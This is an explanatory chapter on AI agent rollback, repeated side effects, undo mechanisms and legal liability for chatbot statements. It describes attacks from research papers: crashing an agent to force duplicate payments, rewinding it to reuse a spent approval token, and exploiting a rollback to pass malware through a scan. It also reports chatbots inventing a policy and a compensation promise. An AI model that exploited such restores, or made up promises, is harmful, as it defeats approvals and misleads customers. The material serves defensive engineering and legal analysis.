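| Event | Agent's working state | Bank's records |
|---|---|---|
| The framework saves a checkpoint | bill approved, unpaid | no payment |
| The agent pays, using request number 7141 | bill paid | $100 (7141) |
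| The agent crashes, and the framework restores the checkpoint | bill approved, unpaid | $100 (7141) |
| The agent pays again, using request number 3862 | bill paid | $100 (7141), $100 (3862) |

Request numbers are meant to prevent duplicate payments. If a bank receives the same number twice, it makes only one payment. This works with an ordinary program, which sends an identical request when it retries. Here the agent's language model generated a new number, so the bank made a second payment, and both look legitimate in its records.

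*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure action replay. The paper explains that a model's output can vary even at temperature zero, the setting that makes it always choose the most likely token, because rounding in graphics processors differs between runs. After a weight rollback, a different version of the model would write the second request, so the two requests would be even less likely to match.

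The researchers tested this failure with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the open model Qwen3-32B and connected to a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 runs without one. They had placed each checkpoint just before the payment, so the test doesn't measure how often such badly timed restores occur.

A dishonest supplier could cause such a restore on purpose. If the agent confirms receipts through a service the supplier controls, that service can wait for the payment and then crash the agent with a malformed response. Each crash can lead to another payment.

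A partial fix is to have the framework, rather than the model, choose the request number. The framework could compute it from the bill, or save it in the checkpoint before the payment, so that a retry carries the same number. This helps only with services that check such numbers; an email server would probably send the message again.

### Permissions that come back

A restore can also return a permission that the agent has already used. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent to delete a customer's data. A manager approves the deletion with a single-use token, and the agent carries it out. The employee then rewinds the agent to just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no record of using it, so the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data.

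A server that checks only a token's cryptographic signature will accept a used token again, as the test server did in both trials. A server that kept a list of used tokens rejected every attempt. Outside the laboratory, a user of HashiCorp's Vault, a program for storing secrets, reported that a single-use token had reappeared after a restore from a snapshot.

### Tests of current frameworks

Zheng and colleagues found user reports or documentation of similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they examined. CrewAI re-sent emails, n8n repeated charges, and an undo in Cursor reverted the work of unrelated agents. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

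Two studies from August 2026 tested such failures systematically. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, used fixed programs instead of a language model, so any repeated action came from the framework itself. The frameworks differed both in what their documentation promises and in what they did:

- **CrewAI:** The documentation promises to resume "without re-running completed work", but version 1.15.2 ran completed steps again, including ones with outside effects.
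- **LlamaIndex Workflows:** The documentation warns that steps may run again and tells developers to make them safe to repeat.
- **LangGraph:** Version 1.2.9 did not repeat finished work after a pause for human input, but it did after a crash.

A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another can therefore lose protection against repeats without warning. Khan's results also show that a double payment happens only if the framework runs the step again and the request then changes enough to get past the bank's check.

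An agent can repeat an action even when a person has to approve it first. The agent pauses until someone approves the action, and more than one process may then try to resume it. When Khan had several processes resume the same paused run at once, all of them carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test settings, and at least 93% did in the other four. Khan's fix requires each process to claim the approval in a shared database before it runs anything. Only the first process to claim it can proceed.

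The other study, *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range of failures. The researchers ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five systems (1,735 runs in total), restored every run to a randomly chosen checkpoint, and looked for five kinds of failure. The examples below come from the paper.

| Failure | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out part of the agent's state | A record that a file passed its check survives a crash, but the file returns to its unchecked original | 67.2% |
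| Parts of the restored state come from different moments | "Tests passed" remains, next to the code from before the repair | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | A restored mailing list includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
| The agent acts differently the second time | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection had caught | 67.7% |
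| The agent loses its record of an outside action | The agent requests a second access key, and the first stays active with nobody managing it | 2.3% |

The first and fourth rates are high partly because a difference counted if it could change the outcome of the task, even if no harm followed. The last rate is low because most tasks used local files, databases or simulated environments and made little use of outside services.

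Wu and colleagues built another 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and crashed the software between taking each action and recording it. When the software acted before recording, 90 of the 96 workflows went wrong after the restore, because the agent could repeat an action it had already taken, such as making a payment twice. When the software recorded the action first, 93 went wrong, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened, such as a payment that was still due.

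### A log outside the agent's state

The agent pays twice because the only record of its payment is in the state that the restore replaces. Let c stand for the agent's working state and E, as before, for external state. A restore takes

(c₁, E₁) to (c₀, E₁)

and c₀ contains nothing about the payment. If the operator keeps a log L of outside effects separately, the restore takes

(c₁, L₁, E₁) to (c₀, L₁, E₁)

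and the payment is still on record.

ACRFence is a design for such a log. A program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call, including the tool and the details of the request. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It disregards details that normally change, such as request numbers and times, and concentrates on those that express the purpose, such as the amount and recipient. The program then responds in one of three ways:

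| After the restore, the agent tries to | Response |
|---|---|
| pay the same supplier $100 under a new request number | return the bank's recorded answer without paying again |
| pay a different supplier | block the call, show the earlier entry, and require an explicit decision to start a new branch |
| use an approval that it has already spent | warn the agent before it makes the call |

The second response allows a deliberate change of plan, since people often rewind an agent to have it do something else.

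Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the attacks but have not built or tested this remedy. They acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or that an attacker could trick it. A mistake might happen if the same supplier sends two genuine bills for $100. If the log contains the first payment and the restored agent tries to pay the second bill, the model might mistake this for a repeat of the first payment and return the old receipt, leaving the supplier $100 short.

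The log runs in a separate program, so it can survive a crash of the agent, but that program can also crash between taking an action and recording it. To allow for this, it could write an entry before sending a payment and complete the entry when the bank answers. If an entry has no answer, the payment may or may not have gone through, and the operator would need to ask the bank. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that agents need support from outside the checkpoint, such as durable records of effects and request numbers that stay the same.

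Ding and colleagues describe another approach, in which the software rebuilds the agent's whole state from an append-only log. It can replay a run exactly, with the same request numbers, but the log keeps growing.

A log of outside effects would also help after a weight rollback. If each entry included the model version that took the action, the operator could list everything the faulty version had done in other companies' systems.

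### What a coding agent's rewind leaves out

Coding agents such as Cline, which works inside a programmer's code editor, let users rewind changes to their files. According to Wu and colleagues, Cline keeps a hidden version history of the project and saves a checkpoint after each file change or terminal command. The user can restore the files, the task history (the conversation and the steps taken so far), or both.

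| What the agent changed | Does restoring a Cline checkpoint undo it? |
|---|---|
| a file in the project | yes, if the user restores the files |
| the task history | yes, if the user restores the history |
| a file outside the project | no |
| software installed on the computer | no |
| a running program or service | no |
| an account, message or database at another company | no |

Restoring only one of the two parts can cause new errors. In one of the researchers' attacks, Cline set up email forwarding on a test mailbox, then switched to a real mailbox for a harmless check. The user restored the task history to a point before the forwarding step. Cline repeated that step, but the mail service still had the real mailbox selected, so the service forwarded real messages.

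By default, Hermes, another agent, leaves files larger than 10 megabytes out of its checkpoints and keeps no more than 20 checkpoints per project. A rollback restores the project's files but removes only the latest turn of the conversation. The researchers used this to get malware past a security scan. The agent cleaned the code and scanned it, then a rollback restored the infected files but left the "passed" result in the conversation.

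E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated environments, saves the files and memory of the whole environment, including running programs. In the tests, it showed no missing or inconsistent internal state, but it cannot restore another company's database.

A rewind can also erase other people's work. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file, changed a different paragraph themselves, and then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. This deleted the later change in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the original, the agent's edit and the current file removed only the agent's work. When both edits affected the same line, a person had to decide how to resolve the conflict.

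A similar database test shows why this loss is easy to miss. An agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check against that state would have passed.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a user of the coding agent Aider who undid a bad edit and lost their own uncommitted work. In Kilo Code, an undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

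### Sagas and compensating actions

For actions that a rewind cannot reach, an operator needs compensating actions, new actions that offset the old ones. The database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic way of using them in 1987, which they called a saga. The developer pairs each step Tᵢ of a long process with a compensating action Cᵢ. If the process fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

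T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

The order in which actions are undone matters when a later action depends on an earlier one. If an agent created a folder and then put a file in it, the agent should remove the file before the folder.

Suppose Marta asks her assistant to arrange a customer's trip for 12 July, and it books everything for 12 June.

| Step | Booking | Price | Compensating action | Money back |
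|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | hotel | €240 | cancel free of charge | €240 |
| 2 | flight | €180 | cancel for a €50 fee | €130 |
| 3 | opera ticket | €90 | none | €0 |

Marta notices the next day. The assistant works backwards through the bookings. It can't undo the opera ticket purchase, but it cancels the flight and then the hotel. She gets back €370 of the €510.

Buying the non-refundable opera ticket last is still sensible, and Zhai and colleagues also suggest postponing irreversible steps. If the flight had been sold out, the assistant could have cancelled the hotel and lost nothing, whereas buying the opera ticket first would have cost Marta €90. But this order protects only against failures during the booking process. Nobody notices the wrong date until all three bookings are complete, when their order no longer affects the loss. A provider that discovers a faulty release after several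 days is usually in the same position.

Delay can increase the loss. If the hotel allows free cancellation only until 5 June and Marta notices on 6 June, she may lose another €240.

Compensating actions can go wrong like any other outside action. If Marta's assistant refunds a customer by bank transfer, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint saved before the refund, it may send the money twice. An effect log therefore has to include compensating actions.

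### How reversible an action is

Zhai and colleagues sort agents' actions into four classes.

| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | does not change the outside world | reading a file, searching a database | none |
| Reversible | has an exact inverse | creating a file, setting a flag | usually small |
| Compensable | has no exact inverse, but another action leads to an acceptable result | sending an email, booking a ticket | always more than zero |
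| Irreversible | has no compensating action, or only one that costs too much | a settled payment, deleting the only copy of some data | no amount is enough |

The name of the first class is slightly misleading. "Idempotent" normally describes an action that has no further effect when repeated, and some of these actions do change something. Setting an account to "closed" changes the account, but doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Such an action is safe to repeat after a restore, but it may still need undoing.

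Waghmare and Sufi use five classes and stricter conditions. They classified 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software.

| Class | Condition | Tools | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing changes outside | 333 | act freely |
| R1, restorable | someone saved the earlier state, the agent can restore it, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | act, then notify |
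| R2, compensable | a further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | 18 | ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs a person, an outside procedure or unlimited effort | 39 | ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | nothing can recall or offset the effect | 115 | never act alone |

Of the 203 tools that change something, only 49 are in R1 or R2. The class labels are drafts, and they describe what a tool can do, not how often agents use it. One of the researchers reviewed a sample with suggestions from an AI system and agreed with 75 of 148 labels. He placed 67 tools in a higher class, meaning their effects would be harder to undo, and six in a lower one.

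The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to an outsider in R4, because a correction cannot make the recipient forget the first message. R4, the stricter class, seems more realistic for the email that promised Mr Okafor his €480.

R3 has no direct counterpart in the four-class scheme. It covers damage that the agent cannot repair but a person might, for example by restoring someone's access to an account. Knowing quickly what the agent did helps an operator most in these cases.

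A developer can also use such classes to stop an action before it happens. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each step u of a possible recovery a score φ(u) between 0 and 1, where 1 means exact recovery and 0 means none. The score for the whole recovery sequence π is that of its weakest step:

φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over all steps u in π

Marta's trip would score 0 because of the opera ticket, even if the assistant could easily cancel the hotel. The system blocks an action if the score is below 0.8.

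Blocking actions can make an agent worse at its tasks. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, POLAR raised the average task score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of six models did better with it on airline tasks, but stronger models often did worse. The score measures completed tasks, so it does not show how much harm the blocking prevented.

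*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that before changing an agent, the operator should test the rollback procedure, identify side effects that nobody can reverse, and apply stricter controls to the actions that cause them. For changes to memory or outside systems, the procedure may also need a memory snapshot and compensating transactions.

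### How well undo systems work

SagaLLM applies sagas to plans made by several language models. According to Kang and colleagues, it writes the compensating actions while it constructs the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. As Ding and colleagues point out, this assumes that each step has a compensating action and that the system can reconstruct the earlier state, but neither is true of Marta's opera ticket.

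STRATUS repairs faults in cloud computing systems. It divides each repair into limited transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and records its actions on a stack so that it can reverse the most recent first. The fault's severity score determines whether STRATUS keeps a change or has an "Undo Agent" reverse it. This works best where the operator controls the machines, and an operator rarely controls another company's payment or email system.

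Kang and colleagues tested a simplified adaptation of SagaLLM on the same customer-service tasks. It scored higher than an unprotected agent in 7 of the 18 combinations. With Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, the average score rose from 0.35 to 0.44, but with gpt-oss-120B on shop tasks it fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The scores do not measure how often the system undid a mistake, and the original SagaLLM might perform differently.

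Zhai and colleagues had the clearest experimental success, with an undo procedure for users who change their minds during a task. The procedure finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and is either compensable (its effects can be offset) or irreversible. It returns to the point just before that action, offsets the actions taken since and continues the task. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, on tasks such as planning an event or a trip, the results were about as good as those from restarting the task, and restarting wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

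These conditions were favourable because the tools were simulated and each was labelled with its reversibility class. The published procedure also undoes actions from earliest to latest, the opposite of a saga's order, and this could fail when a later action depends on an earlier one. In a real clean-up, the operator would first have to find out what the agent did and whether the other company offers a way to reverse it.

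Results from ordinary use look much worse. Hapuarachchi searched public records for reports about recovery in 38 coding agents and other agent systems, and found 128 cases where someone had used a recovery mechanism in a real run. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome of the other 10 was unclear. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in one of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes did so in one of 15.

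These figures are not failure rates, because 98 of the 128 cases rest only on GitHub issues, which people mostly file when something breaks. AI systems first classified the cases, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. Logs had the best record, with full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and no outright failures. A log lets a person see what happened and repair it, but it does not reverse anything itself.

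None of the 38 systems offered compensating actions for what an agent had done in outside systems. Langflow and Letta came closest, but they only remove their own earlier writes when a later step fails. Compensation appeared only among the study's 12 research systems, three of which had tested it. Hapuarachchi found no sign that anyone used those three in practice.

The wider literature has the same gap. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, 27 expose a rollback mechanism, and none of those reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption, how much state it loses, or how much time and computing power it takes. Fewer than 27 may be able to reverse an agent's actions in outside systems, because restoring an agent's own memory also counts as rollback.

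To fill this gap, Ding and colleagues propose corrupting real agent systems, for example with false memories, half-finished writes and expired permissions, and then measuring how well they recover. Such a test would have to check outside systems as well as the agent. Otherwise an agent could pass because its memory was perfectly restored, even though it had paid the same bill twice.

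## Moffatt v. Air Canada and the promises a chatbot makes

Restoring an agent's checkpoint or a model's old weights does not release a company from what the system has already told a customer. The best-known ruling on such statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which concerns a refund of a few hundred dollars. It was issued by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes.

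### The chatbot's advice

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares to people travelling because of a death in their immediate family. Its chatbot wrote that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the date on their ticket. But the words "bereavement fares" in this answer linked to a page where the airline said it does not accept requests after the trip.

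Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 (amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars) and, five days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November, but the airline refused it.

In February 2023, Moffatt sent Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A representative admitted that the answer contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

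### Why the airline lost

Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. Negligent misrepresentation is a tort, a civil wrong for which the injured person can claim compensation. Moffatt had to show five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. It made an untrue, inaccurate or misleading statement.
3. It did so negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
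5. This reliance caused a loss.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed to the page with the correct information, but did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

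Contract came up only in Air Canada's defence, which relied on terms in its tariff, the document that contains its conditions. Air Canada did not submit the relevant part of the tariff, so Rivers rejected the defence without deciding whether such terms could have protected the airline.

He set the damages to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the misleading advice. He took Moffatt to have paid $1,630.36, subtracted the $979.48 the flights would have cost at bereavement fares, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. Based on the itemized figures in the decision, the amount Moffatt paid should be $10 higher and the bereavement total $10 lower, so Moffatt would have received $20 more without these errors.

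The decision carries little formal weight as a precedent. Other courts do not have to follow its reasoning, although Moffatt could enforce the order through the Provincial Court. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing.

Other courts may still find the decision persuasive. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha argue in *AI chatbots and corporate liability* that South African courts could well reason the same way, although no reported case there has tested the question. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in a commentary also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't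 show whether a language model wrote the answer.

### What a later correction changes

Moffatt's claim was complete in November 2022, after they had relied on the advice and paid the higher fares. The airline's plan to update the chatbot came three months later and could help only future customers. A weight rollback would also have come too late, even if the fault had been in a model's weights.

A correction can still limit a claim if it reaches the customer in time. Marta's assistant told Mr Okafor by email that he would get €480 back, although her terms gave him no refund. He had already cancelled his tour, so he did not cancel in reliance on the email. The table shows what he might claim for misrepresentation under the tribunal's approach, depending on what he did before Marta corrected the mistake.

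| What Mr Okafor did because of the email | His loss |
|---|---|
| nothing | €0 |
| booked another holiday, which he can cancel for €30 | €30 |
| booked a €400 holiday that he can neither cancel nor use | €400 |

If the email had instead created a binding agreement to refund him, he could claim the full €480 in all three cases. The difference between the two grounds was hard to see in Moffatt's case because the loss was roughly equal to the refund the chatbot had described.

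The correction is a compensating action. Marta can send it only if she knows who received the wrong answer, and she would not learn that from her provider's rollback.

### Contracts without a person on one side

A chatbot can also commit a company to a contract. The main US rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act.

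Under the version in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, two automated systems can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. A system and a person can also form one, for instance when the person takes a step they are free to refuse, knowing that it will cause the system to complete the deal. The company's intention to make a contract comes from how it programs and uses the system. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms, so section 14 does not make everything a chatbot says a binding promise.

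The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template with no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that explains each article. Three of them bear on a chatbot's promises:

- **Article 5:** A contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed what the system did.
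- **Article 7:** An action by an automated system counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. This applies even if the outcome was unexpected.
- **Article 10:** A party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system.

Under the guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Like Rivers, UNCITRAL treats the system as a tool with no legal personality. But article 7 covers only whose action it was, and whether that person has to pay depends on other law.

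### When a company can escape a mistaken offer

The guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system produces. Article 8, which countries can choose to leave out, makes an exception. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party may not rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- **(a)** The party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
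- **(b)** The other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

An action is unexpected, in the sense delegates discussed while drafting the article, if it would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. The invented examples below show how the conditions work together.

| Situation | (a) Could the shop not have expected it? | (b) Should the customer have known? | May the customer rely on it under article 8? |
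|---|---|---|---|
| A bot grants a plausible 10% discount | yes | no | yes |
| A bot sells a £10,000 machine for £1 | yes | yes | no |
| The same sale, after the provider had warned the shop that the model was inventing prices | no | yes | yes |

In the third case, the shop can't use article 8 because it left the bot running after the warning. It might still escape under the general law of mistake, which article 8 leaves in place.

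The guide's test is what a company could have expected at the time of the action, so a rollback on Friday doesn't change the assessment of a sale on Wednesday. A public warning on Tuesday could affect both conditions, since it would have given the company reason to expect the error and customers who read the warning reason to suspect one.

Under the US Act, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 when ordering from an automated system can cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct the number. They must also notify the seller promptly, return or destroy what they received as the seller instructs, and not have benefited from it. A company has no matching right to cancel when its own system makes an error. It generally has to rely on the law of mistake, where its case is stronger if the customer had reason to know something was wrong.

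Businesses that trade with each other can settle such questions in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a May 2026 draft of standard clauses for the European Law Institute, which had not yet approved them.

### Disputed offers in 2026

A Toronto car dealer withdrew an offer made by its chatbot and later honoured it, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, which retells a CBC report. Zack Giacomelli had asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back his car. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" texted him an offer of $27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan. He asked for $28,500, and Quinn replied that the amount seemed reasonable and that "the team" would consider it. A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot and had made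 a mistake. The dealer's real offer was $20,000.

Jalopnik overstates Moffatt's case by citing it as evidence that Canadian law requires companies to honour such offers. Moffatt received compensation for a loss caused by wrong information. Giacomelli still had his car, and the article mentions nothing he had bought or given up because of the offer.

A contract claim would also have been difficult. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, by the car dealers' association UCDA, argues that Giacomelli rejected the first offer by asking for more money, and that the dealer withdrew it before he could accept. It adds that there was no signed written contract, which Ontario law requires. UCDA has an interest in this view, and it doesn't discuss Quinn's message "Let's lock in today at 3:30", which Giacomelli could have presented as acceptance of his price. No court decided the point, because the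 dealer agreed to pay the original $27,162.79 after CBC contacted it.

BMW Toronto's sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led Quinn to treat the loan balance as the dealer's offer. If so, replacing the model's weights would not have prevented the error. In response, the dealer now has employees present all buy-back offers.

A customer's knowledge would matter more in a British dispute from February 2026, whose details come from an anonymous Reddit post. The owner of a small business wrote that a customer had got a 25% discount from his chatbot and then bargained it up to 80%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*. The customer ordered goods for more than £8,000 and threatened to go to a small-claims court if the owner cancelled. The outcome is unknown. Under a rule like article 8, the owner could argue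 that anyone who bargained for such a large discount must have known the business would not agree to it. The customer could answer that a business that lets a chatbot negotiate should expect it to give discounts.

Companies also disown chatbot statements that are not offers. In April 2025, the coding company Cursor disowned a policy that its support bot had made up, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

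### A promise from the model's own developer

In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled on a chatbot's promise in a case against the company that developed the underlying model. Song and Wu (2026) describe the dispute in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*. A user named Liang asked the company's general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave him wrong information about a campus. When he objected, it repeated the error and wrote, "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan" (translation from City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*). It also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did, claiming 9,999 yuan.

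The court dismissed his claim. It gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- An AI system is not a legal person, and it cannot act as a company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model to set or communicate a promise of its own.
- Social norms and business practice did not make it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model generated.

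Liang also failed to show that the company was at fault for the wrong information. The court held that a provider must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users clearly about the system's limits, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy, but does not have to guarantee that every answer is right. The company had displayed warnings and used retrieval, in which the system looks up documents before it answers. Liang had no evidence of a loss either. The court found that the error had not materially affected his application decisions, and neither side appealed.

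Rivers and the Hangzhou court both refused to treat a chatbot as a legal person, but they reached opposite conclusions about the companies' liability. The facts explain much of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund rules to a customer on its website, and Moffatt lost money. Liang asked a general chatbot about somebody else's university, and the promise of compensation had nothing to do with any service he was buying. If a shop used the same model to quote its own prices, the Hangzhou court's second and fourth reasons would be weaker, because the shop would have chosen the model to communicate its terms.

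The full judgment was not public when CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) discussed the case. The commentary, by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, does not say what the court would have required if the error had caused serious harm, though the court indicated that providers need stronger safeguards in fields such as health care and psychological counselling.

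### What the model's provider owes

A company that deploys another company's model usually has to answer to its own customers first. Under article 7, the email to Mr Okafor would count as Marta's action because she uses the assistant to run her business. The provider operates the system, but according to the guide, that alone does not make it the user.

UNCITRAL leaves claims against an outside supplier over the system's design or operation to other law. Whether Marta can recover the money from the provider then depends largely on the terms of service between them, which may promise a certain quality, limit compensation, or say who pays when a third party makes a claim. A limit on compensation could leave Marta with the whole cost, but it would not normally reduce what she owes Mr Okafor, who never agreed to it.

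Mr Okafor could try to sue the provider directly. But he has no commercial relationship with it, and Air Canada's duty of care came from its commercial relationship with its customer. If the court reasoned as the Hangzhou court did, he would also have to prove that the provider was at fault and had caused him a loss.

Marta would need evidence of what went wrong. The error could have come from the provider's weights, from the note in her assistant's memory, or from the way she wrote her terms. To test whether the weights caused it, someone would have to rerun her original request on the faulty version. If the provider deleted those weights after the rollback, she would have to rely on its logs.
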